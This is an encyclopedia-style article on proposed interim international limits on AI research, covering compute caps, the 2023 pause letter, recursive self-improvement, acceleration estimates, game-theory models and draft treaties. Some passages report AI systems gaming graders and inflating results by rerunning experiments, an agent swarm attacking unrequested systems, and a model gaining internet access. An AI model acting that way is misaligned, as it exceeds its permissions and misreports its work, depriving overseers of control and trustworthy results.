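# Interim international limits on dangerous AI research

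## What an interim limit on AI research is

An interim limit on AI research is a binding international restriction on particular kinds of AI research that is meant to last only until a fuller agreement replaces it or stated conditions are met. Two states would create a very small interim limit if they agreed that, for one year, no AI system on their territory could change its own training without human approval. No such limit was in force anywhere in early December 2026, but several proposals were under discussion, most of them aimed at AI systems that do AI research.

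In the example, "change its own training" describes an activity, and research that an agreement limits in this way is restricted research. The exception for human approval determines how strict the restriction is. If the two states require developers to declare each approved case and let inspectors monitor it, the activity becomes controlled research, which is allowed but watched. If they remove the exception, it becomes banned research. "For one year" is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it. "Agree" has to mean that both states accept a legal duty, which makes the rule binding, because a state that drops a mere promise may face political consequences but breaks no law.

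The same sentence could stand in other kinds of document, with quite different effects. A full AI treaty would cover much more ground, probably with a permanent body to run it, and would have no planned end. An interim limit may well take the legal form of a treaty too, so the difference lies in scope and duration. A national law binds the companies and laboratories of one country, whose legislature can repeal it alone and whose rivals abroad can ignore it. (The two states in the example would probably each need such a law anyway, since an agreement between governments does not usually put duties on a company directly.)

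A political declaration records what leaders want or intend. For instance, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which a group of heads of state and government signed in September 2026, asks UN members to "explore" creating an international institution, which is a request rather than an obligation they could breach.

A company's voluntary pause is an even weaker constraint, because the company that makes the promise also decides when it ends. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. President Trump also signed it, but his signature did not make it law. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports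 or impose sanctions.

### Why a cap on training runs leaves a gap

The first proposals to slow AI down concentrated on the size of training runs. Later ones also cover research, because AI progress depends on more than computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names three main inputs: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). Algorithms are the methods, including the model's design and the procedure by which it learns. Data is what the model learns from, such as text, images and computer code.

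OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) of compute, according to the *Summary* of a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. By 2025, about 30 models had passed that mark. The most advanced models at any given time are called frontier AI, so the term covers different models as the field advances.

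A rule can apply to research, training or deployment. Research produces and tests new methods. Training applies a method to data, using a given amount of compute, to produce a model. Deployment puts the model to use, by the public or by the developer's own staff. These stages overlap. To test a new method, a researcher usually has to train a small model with it, and a company can deploy a finished model internally to do research on the next one. The rule in the opening example involves all three stages because it concerns a model already in use inside a company that does research that changes training.

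The only binding AI treaty that states have concluded so far leaves much AI research outside its scope. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024 and calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). Article 3 excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention also excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Its clause on moratoriums (temporary halts) only obliges parties to assess whether certain *uses* of AI call for one.

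The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification, by the European Union.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Its practical advantage is that large training runs need many specialised chips, which come from very few suppliers and are much easier to find than ideas. Algorithmic progress weakens the threshold because better methods yield the same capability from less compute.

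A simplified calculation shows the effect. Treat a model's capability as depending on "effective compute", the product *E* × *C*, where *C* is the compute spent on training and *E* is the efficiency of the methods. Now suppose a treaty caps *C* at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If researchers find a method that needs half the compute for the same result, *E* doubles, and a run exactly at the cap gives what 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have given before. After three such discoveries it gives what 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> would have given, and nobody has broken the rule. The same discoveries also make the old frontier cheaper to reach. A model that once took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP now takes 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>, far below the cap and within the means of many more developers. (The halvings are invented round numbers. Real gains are uneven, and some methods help large models more than small ones.)

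Regulators could lower the cap as methods improve, and the MIRI draft provides for a technical body to do this. But each cut brings smaller and more numerous computers under the rule, and at some point inspectors can no longer find them all. This is the main reason for restricting research itself. A given cap stays effective for longer if new methods arrive slowly or not at all.

Much AI research could escape a cap on large training runs. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop, or roughly 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in total. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and eight of them would cost about $250,000 at MIRI's 2025 prices. 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP is one ten-thousandth of the GPT-4 mark and a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft, a strict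 one, would begin to monitor a training run. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-H100 cluster in the world.

That figure counts innovations without weighting them by importance, so the half that needed little compute may have contributed much less than half of the progress. Scher gives two reasons to suspect that large experiments matter more than the count suggests. Practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small tests fail at scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of several of the most consequential innovations depends on the size of the training run. This evidence suggests that a cap would also slow algorithmic progress, by denying researchers the large tests that separate good ideas from bad ones. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research, so the size of this effect is unknown. The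 case for research limits is therefore stronger for people who think small experiments can produce much of the progress than for those who think they produce mostly false leads.

A developer can also improve a model without using more compute by training it on better data, so Scher argues that a durable halt would have to address all three inputs.

### From the pause letter to limits on self-improving AI

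The proposal that made a pause a public issue would have limited the training of AI systems, not research in this sense. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories wanted a "public and verifiable" pause that included all the key actors. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. If the companies would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

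In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute denied that it wanted a ban on all AI research and development or on systems already on the market. The letter covered only the largest training runs. A laboratory could have complied fully while spending the six months on better algorithms, then trained a stronger model with the same compute. The signatories also asked for research to shift towards making existing systems safer and easier to interpret, but they proposed no rule to require it.

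Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the letter also didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause. No pause took place. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the physicist who had organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he described as stuck in a "race to the bottom". In his account, each might prefer a slower pace, but none could slow down alone. If he was right, the bigger problem was that the pause was voluntary, rather than how long it was meant to last, and the obvious remedy is a binding rule on all the competitors.

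The Future of Life Institute's next major attempt, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, dropped both the time limit and the reference to a particular model. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. By August 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures.

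Superintelligence here means, roughly, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The exact definition would matter in a legal text. The statement's preamble refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), an announcement for the same institute, refers to AI that outperforms all humans at *most* such tasks, which a system could do much sooner. A prohibition on an outcome also leaves unclear which research it covers. For example, a researcher working on a more efficient training method cannot tell from the statement whether the work counts as developing superintelligence.

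The signatories differed over what they had signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it only demanded adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Hardin also reports a US poll in which 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported continuing unregulated development. The institute released that poll together with its own statement, so it shows sympathy for the idea more than support for any particular rule.

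During 2026, attention moved from the outcome to one route towards it, recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI designs and builds better AI, which does the same in turn, with little or no human involvement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the AI company Anthropic was urging its rivals towards a form of arms control. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how incidents and warnings from researchers had put self-improving AI at the centre of public debate by mid-September. Martin thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

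Calls for limits followed within days. Civil society organisations published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) at the UN General Assembly, asking governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. They objected that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The Future of Life Institute made a similar demand on 28 September in its policy director's statement, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026), and repeated it in stronger terms in November.

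Campaigners had earlier called for a ceiling on the size of training runs, in the 2023 letter, and for a ban on building superintelligence, in the 2025 statement. A limit on self-improvement would instead restrict a way of doing research, whatever the size of the run and however far off superintelligence may be. It would also raise a problem of definition that the earlier proposals did not, because developers already use AI for much of their ordinary work.

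### What states had agreed by early December 2026

Governments had also acted, but none of their agreements set a binding limit on AI research. The most important talks were between the United States and China. During a state visit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and that the Chinese government's version of the same passage uses "AI". The agreed purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, which doesn't require either government to restrict anything.

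The two leaders went further in November. After they met in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement is substantive and, like the opening example, keeps a human in the decision, but it covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit research. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work.

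Elsewhere, the newest text was the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) of 9 November, in which six states and a number of AI companies promised to cooperate on evaluating frontier models. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign had asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks of that year left, governments had not agreed on a binding red line for research.

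## Deciding whether to restrict research before a treaty exists

One argument for an early limit is that treaties take a long time. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which does not restrict most research, had a single ratification two years after it opened for signature. Arms control has been slower. In a June 2026 paper on self-improvement, Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, as an example of verified restraint. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic also concedes in the paper that such regimes took decades to build and that AI developers "don't have that long".

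Supporters of an early limit add that AI is now speeding up AI research, so the research advances further during each year of negotiation than it did the year before. They also argue that no developer can safely stop alone in the meantime because, in the words of the Anthropic paper, "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". The evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research has improved a good deal since the paper came out.

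### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed study comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 of its staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

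According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did over the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If that pace held, Anthropic's models would improve as much during three years of treaty negotiations as they would have in almost six years at the old rate.

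The estimate is sensitive to the choice of method and data, though. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Read literally, that means Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026)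 reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions matter to a government that has to base its decision on public figures. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section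 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are higher. In a July note, METR (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its engineers were producing eight times as much code. Coding is only part of research, so the note uses a standard economic formula (Cobb–Douglas) in which total output rises by a factor of *M*<sup>β</sup>, where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of working time previously spent coding. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half the lines were padding, *M* would be 4 and the factor would drop to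 2.

Workers' own estimates are a little lower. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that the value of their work had increased by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, and METR saw reasons to suspect that even this was too high. A laboratory also speeds up by less than its researchers do, because their experiments still have to wait for compute.

Faster progress does not prove that AI is doing the research. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Reasoning models are an improvement in the product, and human researchers could have developed them without much help from AI.

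Epoch AI later tested directly whether models could do a research project unaided (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training technique, meaning a way to improve a model after its main training. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their techniques with a recent human one that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

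Both models also inflated their results by repeating near-identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye point out that a human would have to check everything such a system reports, which removes much of the point of using it. Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. However, this was only one task, judged against one human method, and the newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up.

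The two studies are compatible. In October 2026 AI seems to have made human researchers much faster without being able to replace them. A ban on research that AI does entirely by itself would have stopped very little research then, and the acceleration METR measured would have continued.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, a treaty on the usual timetable would come too late. Their main evidence, however,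 is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so readers who distrust such estimates have little reason to trust the forecasts.

### What the extra time would be for

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the best-known argument for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it helps to build the next generation. Second, a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

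Amodei thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense at the time because nobody could have used the pause well. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show the relevant faults, so researchers can now study them. Amodei believes spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

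*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing AI development and calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". The slower pace would come first through outside evaluators working inside companies, then through coordination among democracies, and finally through coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) disagrees about how much time is needed. Lifland and colleagues think making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so they think a domestic slowdown is not enough. They would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try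 very hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Much of the disagreement about interim limits stems from different estimates of how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two is enough, one country with a comfortable lead might manage without an agreement. If it takes a decade, only an agreement with the main rival can provide the time, and an interim limit is useful mainly because it keeps either side from winning the race during the negotiations.

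Some critics doubt that Anthropic sincerely wants a slowdown. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, notes that the company's June paper came out days after it confidentially filed to go public. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told him that the paper was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that a pause was "literally impossible", since Elon Musk would never agree to one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while trying to lead on safety, and so encourages others to race. These are good reasons not to let a company draft the rule, but weaker reasons not to have one, because a binding rule would not depend on Musk's consent.

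### When a mutual limit would be stable

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses a simple game to show that whether two rivals would keep such a limit after agreeing to it depends on how large the danger is and on whether two dangerous projects are worse than one. Two players, who could be companies or countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both players equally.

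Each cell in the table gives A's payoff, then B's. The case where only B starts mirrors the case where only A does. The first four columns of numbers are Conitzer's. The last extends them by adding a penalty of 0.5 for a player who starts while the other holds back.

| | *r* = 0.25, risks add up | *r* = 0.75, risks add up | *r* = 1.5, risks add up | *r* = 1.5, risks do not add up | *r* = 0.75, risks add up, with penalty |
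|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −2, −2 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Only A starts | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.75 | −0.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −1.5 | −0.25, −0.75 |
| Neither starts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose *r* = 0.75 and the risks add up. If B holds back, A gets 0.25 by starting and 0 by holding back. If B starts, A gets −0.5 by starting and −0.75 by holding back. A therefore starts whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both start and get −0.5, though each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a race that nobody wants.

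A limit on research is useful to both players only when the risk is moderate. If starting gains a player 1 and adds a risk that lowers each player's payoff by *r*, and the risks add up, then starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. Each player therefore benefits from starting when *r* is below 1. If both start, each player's payoff changes by 1 − 2*r*, which is negative when *r* is above 0.5, so between 0.5 and 1 both would be better off if neither started. Below 0.5, both are better off racing. Above 1, starting hurts even the player who does it, and a well-informed player would hold back without a treaty.

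Between those values, a mutual limit holds only if something, such as a penalty, changes the payoffs. A player who breaks the limit alone gains 1 − *r*, or 0.25 in this example, so complying is better if the expected penalty is above 0.25. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty itself has to be above 0.5. In the last column, the mutual limit is stable, since a player who leaves it goes from 0 to −0.25. But a race is also stable, so even with the penalty the players have to coordinate on restraint. When the other player has already started and nobody is left to impose the penalty, starting gives −0.5 and holding back gives −0.75.

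The column where *r* is 1.5 and risks do not add up has the same structure without a penalty. Conitzer assumes here that self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, so a second project adds no danger. A does best to hold back if B does, but if B starts, the danger is there anyway and A might as well take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither gains by blowing out a candle while the other's is burning. They would probably both be burning candles only out of habit, because the candles used to be tiny and harmless. AI developers may be in a similar position, since they are all used to everyone pushing ahead.

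A limit in that situation depends mainly on assuring each side that the other has stopped, and less on punishment. Other analyses support this. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes work by researchers at MIT and Columbia which finds that trust and transparency can make a slowdown among rival AI companies possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel et al., 2026) models two countries deciding whether to build superintelligence, and finds conditions under which a moratorium serves each country's own interest. The two players choose once, at the same time, between only two options, so the model leaves out the long period beforehand when one side might pull ahead.

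Sceptics expect a limit to fail during that run-up. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one who says "breakout" would be too easy close to superintelligence, because the first to get there might gain a decisive advantage. The game can represent this with a larger benefit for a player who starts alone. If that benefit is 3 instead of 1 and *r* is 1.5, a player who breaks the limit gains 1.5, so the limit holds only if the expected penalty is greater than 1.5. Few penalties that states impose on each other are as large as the benefit of permanent dominance, so a limit is easier to keep if the parties adopt it while dominance still looks distant.

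The players also have to agree roughly on *r*, which nobody knows. Suppose one government puts it at 0.25 and the other at 0.75. The first expects to gain 0.5 from a race in which both take part and nothing from a mutual limit, so it has no reason to sign. Conitzer argues that even specialists have no clear framework for thinking about where self-improvement would lead. The governments may therefore need a shared assessment of the risk before they can reach an agreement, and the US–China dialogue that began in September could at least produce that assessment.

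### What one company's restraint achieves

Two leading companies have already held back voluntarily. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios reported. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards it put in place, including a system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The September pause lasted 11 days and can hardly have delayed OpenAI by much more than that, but its competitors were free to keep working.

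Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk data, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into improving capabilities. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

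Lifland reports a much smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research, which the 2023 letter would also have allowed.

The 14-day wait does better because it restricts how the company uses its models in research. If a leading developer kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the model predicts that AI would become able to do all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later (both medians). The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay those points by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. All these estimates come from one group's model and have wide error margins. The comparison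 between them is more reliable than the numbers, and it suggests that rules on research would cause more delay than rules on when a training run may start.

Amodei and Lifland may both be right, since Amodei is talking about the cost to Anthropic and Lifland about the benefit to everyone else. A company that stops alone pays the whole cost and delays the danger only slightly, because its rivals carry on. But the cost may be lower than companies fear. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

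### Objections and replies

One objection to a limit is that it would delay medical cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die for each year that cures are delayed. Supporters of a limit can reply that existing models would stay in use, including in medicine, and that cures could still come later, while nobody could undo a loss of control over AI. The objection is stronger against an open-ended ban than against a one-year limit, and it gives drafters a reason to exempt any research that does not make AI more capable.

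A limit could also hold back safety research. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, a halt in 2023 would have frozen safety research too, and a halt now might freeze work on problems that only appear in stronger models. Many researchers also hope to have AI do much of the safety work, which a strict rule on AI that does AI research could forbid. Conitzer is sceptical, because if humans hand over alignment research completely, their last piece of alignment work is building the system that takes over, and they would have to get it right without understanding what comes next. Safety work could continue under a limit as controlled research, but this only partly solves the problem, because a method that makes a model easier to direct often makes it more useful as well.

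A limit that freezes the field also raises a worry about power, because it protects whoever is ahead when it starts. The leading companies keep the best models, newcomers may be unable to catch up, and a few officials and inspectors learn secrets that nobody else may see. Sceptics quoted by Stokel-Walker already suspect Anthropic of using warnings as a business strategy. But a race would also concentrate power, perhaps more quickly, since a company whose models build better models can get far ahead of everyone else. The redactions in METR's assessment show that the most important facts about the race are already known to very few people. A limit that only closed the field to new entrants would deserve the criticism that it protects the leaders, but one that made companies declare their research to a public body would spread knowledge of the race a little.

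The most common objection is that a limit would benefit countries that do not sign it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by Roussel and colleagues about their paper, quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, China probably would not join, and its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a limit that takes effect only when both countries have accepted it. The remaining danger would be that one of them cheats. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways of slowing China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But a lead of a few months would not cover the many years that Lifland thinks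 necessary, so this reply supports a short limit better than a long one.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan urge governments to put their effort into reforming institutions instead. They call resilience (society's ability to absorb harm from AI) the most neglected defence. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine what AI does to society. Anthropic's June paper makes a similar point about bottlenecks when it observes, in a passage Conitzer quotes, that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

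How far resilience can replace a limit depends on what self-improvement would produce. Conitzer distinguishes a stronger version of today's AI, which mostly acts through computers, from AI that runs factories and robots by itself, and from AI whose thinking humans could no longer follow. Better cybersecurity is a sensible defence against stronger versions of today's systems, and would be worth having even if self-improvement failed. Nobody knows what resilience to AI that humans cannot follow would involve. A limit could also support resilience by giving institutions some of the years they need to reform. But both policies draw on the same small pool of officials and technical experts, which is a practical reason to keep an early limit narrow.

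## Defining the restricted research by subject, compute or capability

Even writers who favour a limit on AI research tend to leave open exactly which research it should cover. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends restricting only research that increases general AI capabilities, but does not work out the exact scope. Scher treats the question as outside the subject of his paper on verification.

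Drafters have tried capping training compute, listing subjects of research, describing a capability that nobody may create, and forbidding certain behaviours and uses of AI. A good definition lets researchers find out before they start whether the rule covers their project. It should also cover most dangerous work and little harmless work, and somebody must have the power to change it as the field changes.

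### Training compute

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti drafted a treaty with two compute thresholds. States would prohibit "the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers of systems between 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and that cap would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules. The ban on possession would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on the market.

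*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, keeps the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for training new models, which it calls the "Strict Threshold", but lets people go on using old ones. It also bans post-training runs above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and counts all further training of existing models as post-training. A run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the cap would be below the frontier from the first day.

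These thresholds are part of an agreement of fifteen articles. The United States and China lead a coalition of states and are the first members of its Executive Council, while a Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. Articles IV to VII cover training and chips, Articles VIII and IX cover research, and the later ones cover inspections, disputes, enforcement and withdrawal. The agreement would have no end date, so it is not an interim limit, but a drafter could use its definitions in one.

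A rule on chips complements the thresholds by requiring any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, so they need about a week for 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about two years for 10<sup>24</sup>. Somebody could therefore exceed the cap on an unmonitored cluster, but only very slowly.

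Both drafts use compute because a developer can calculate it before a training run starts. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training.

Even a numerical cap needs careful wording. Miotti counts only 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a company could argue that hardly any of its training counts. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher. But it does not say whether successive runs on the same model count together toward the cap. A company could ask for approval of ten post-training runs of 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each, which would each be under the cap but would total nine times the cap.

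A compute threshold covers some harmless work, since a large model for self-driving cars may take as much compute to train as a chatbot. The MIRI draft lets the technical body grant exemptions for such cases, subject to a veto by the Executive Council.

The threshold also misses dangerous work on small computers. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controlling AI that could be used as a weapon, notes that small, specialised systems can have dangerous capabilities if developers train them on carefully chosen data. Small experiments that fall below any practical threshold are the bigger gap for a limit on research. Miotti's draft defines "algorithmic improvement", but none of its obligations restricts it.

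As a partial remedy, the MIRI draft would allow runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. A researcher could still invent a better method in small experiments, but could not use it in a medium-sized run until the technical body added it to the list.

States would review Miotti's thresholds at least once a year at a conference in Geneva, and a new international agency would eventually adjust them. The draft describes the thresholds as "imperfect proxies".

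### Subject matter

A definition by subject lists the kinds of research that the parties restrict, whatever the scale. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, contains one such list. It covers improvements to frontier methods that would "improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It also covers methods for training AI across scattered sites or on consumer hardware, AI paradigms other than machine learning, advances in making AI chips, and the design of better chips.

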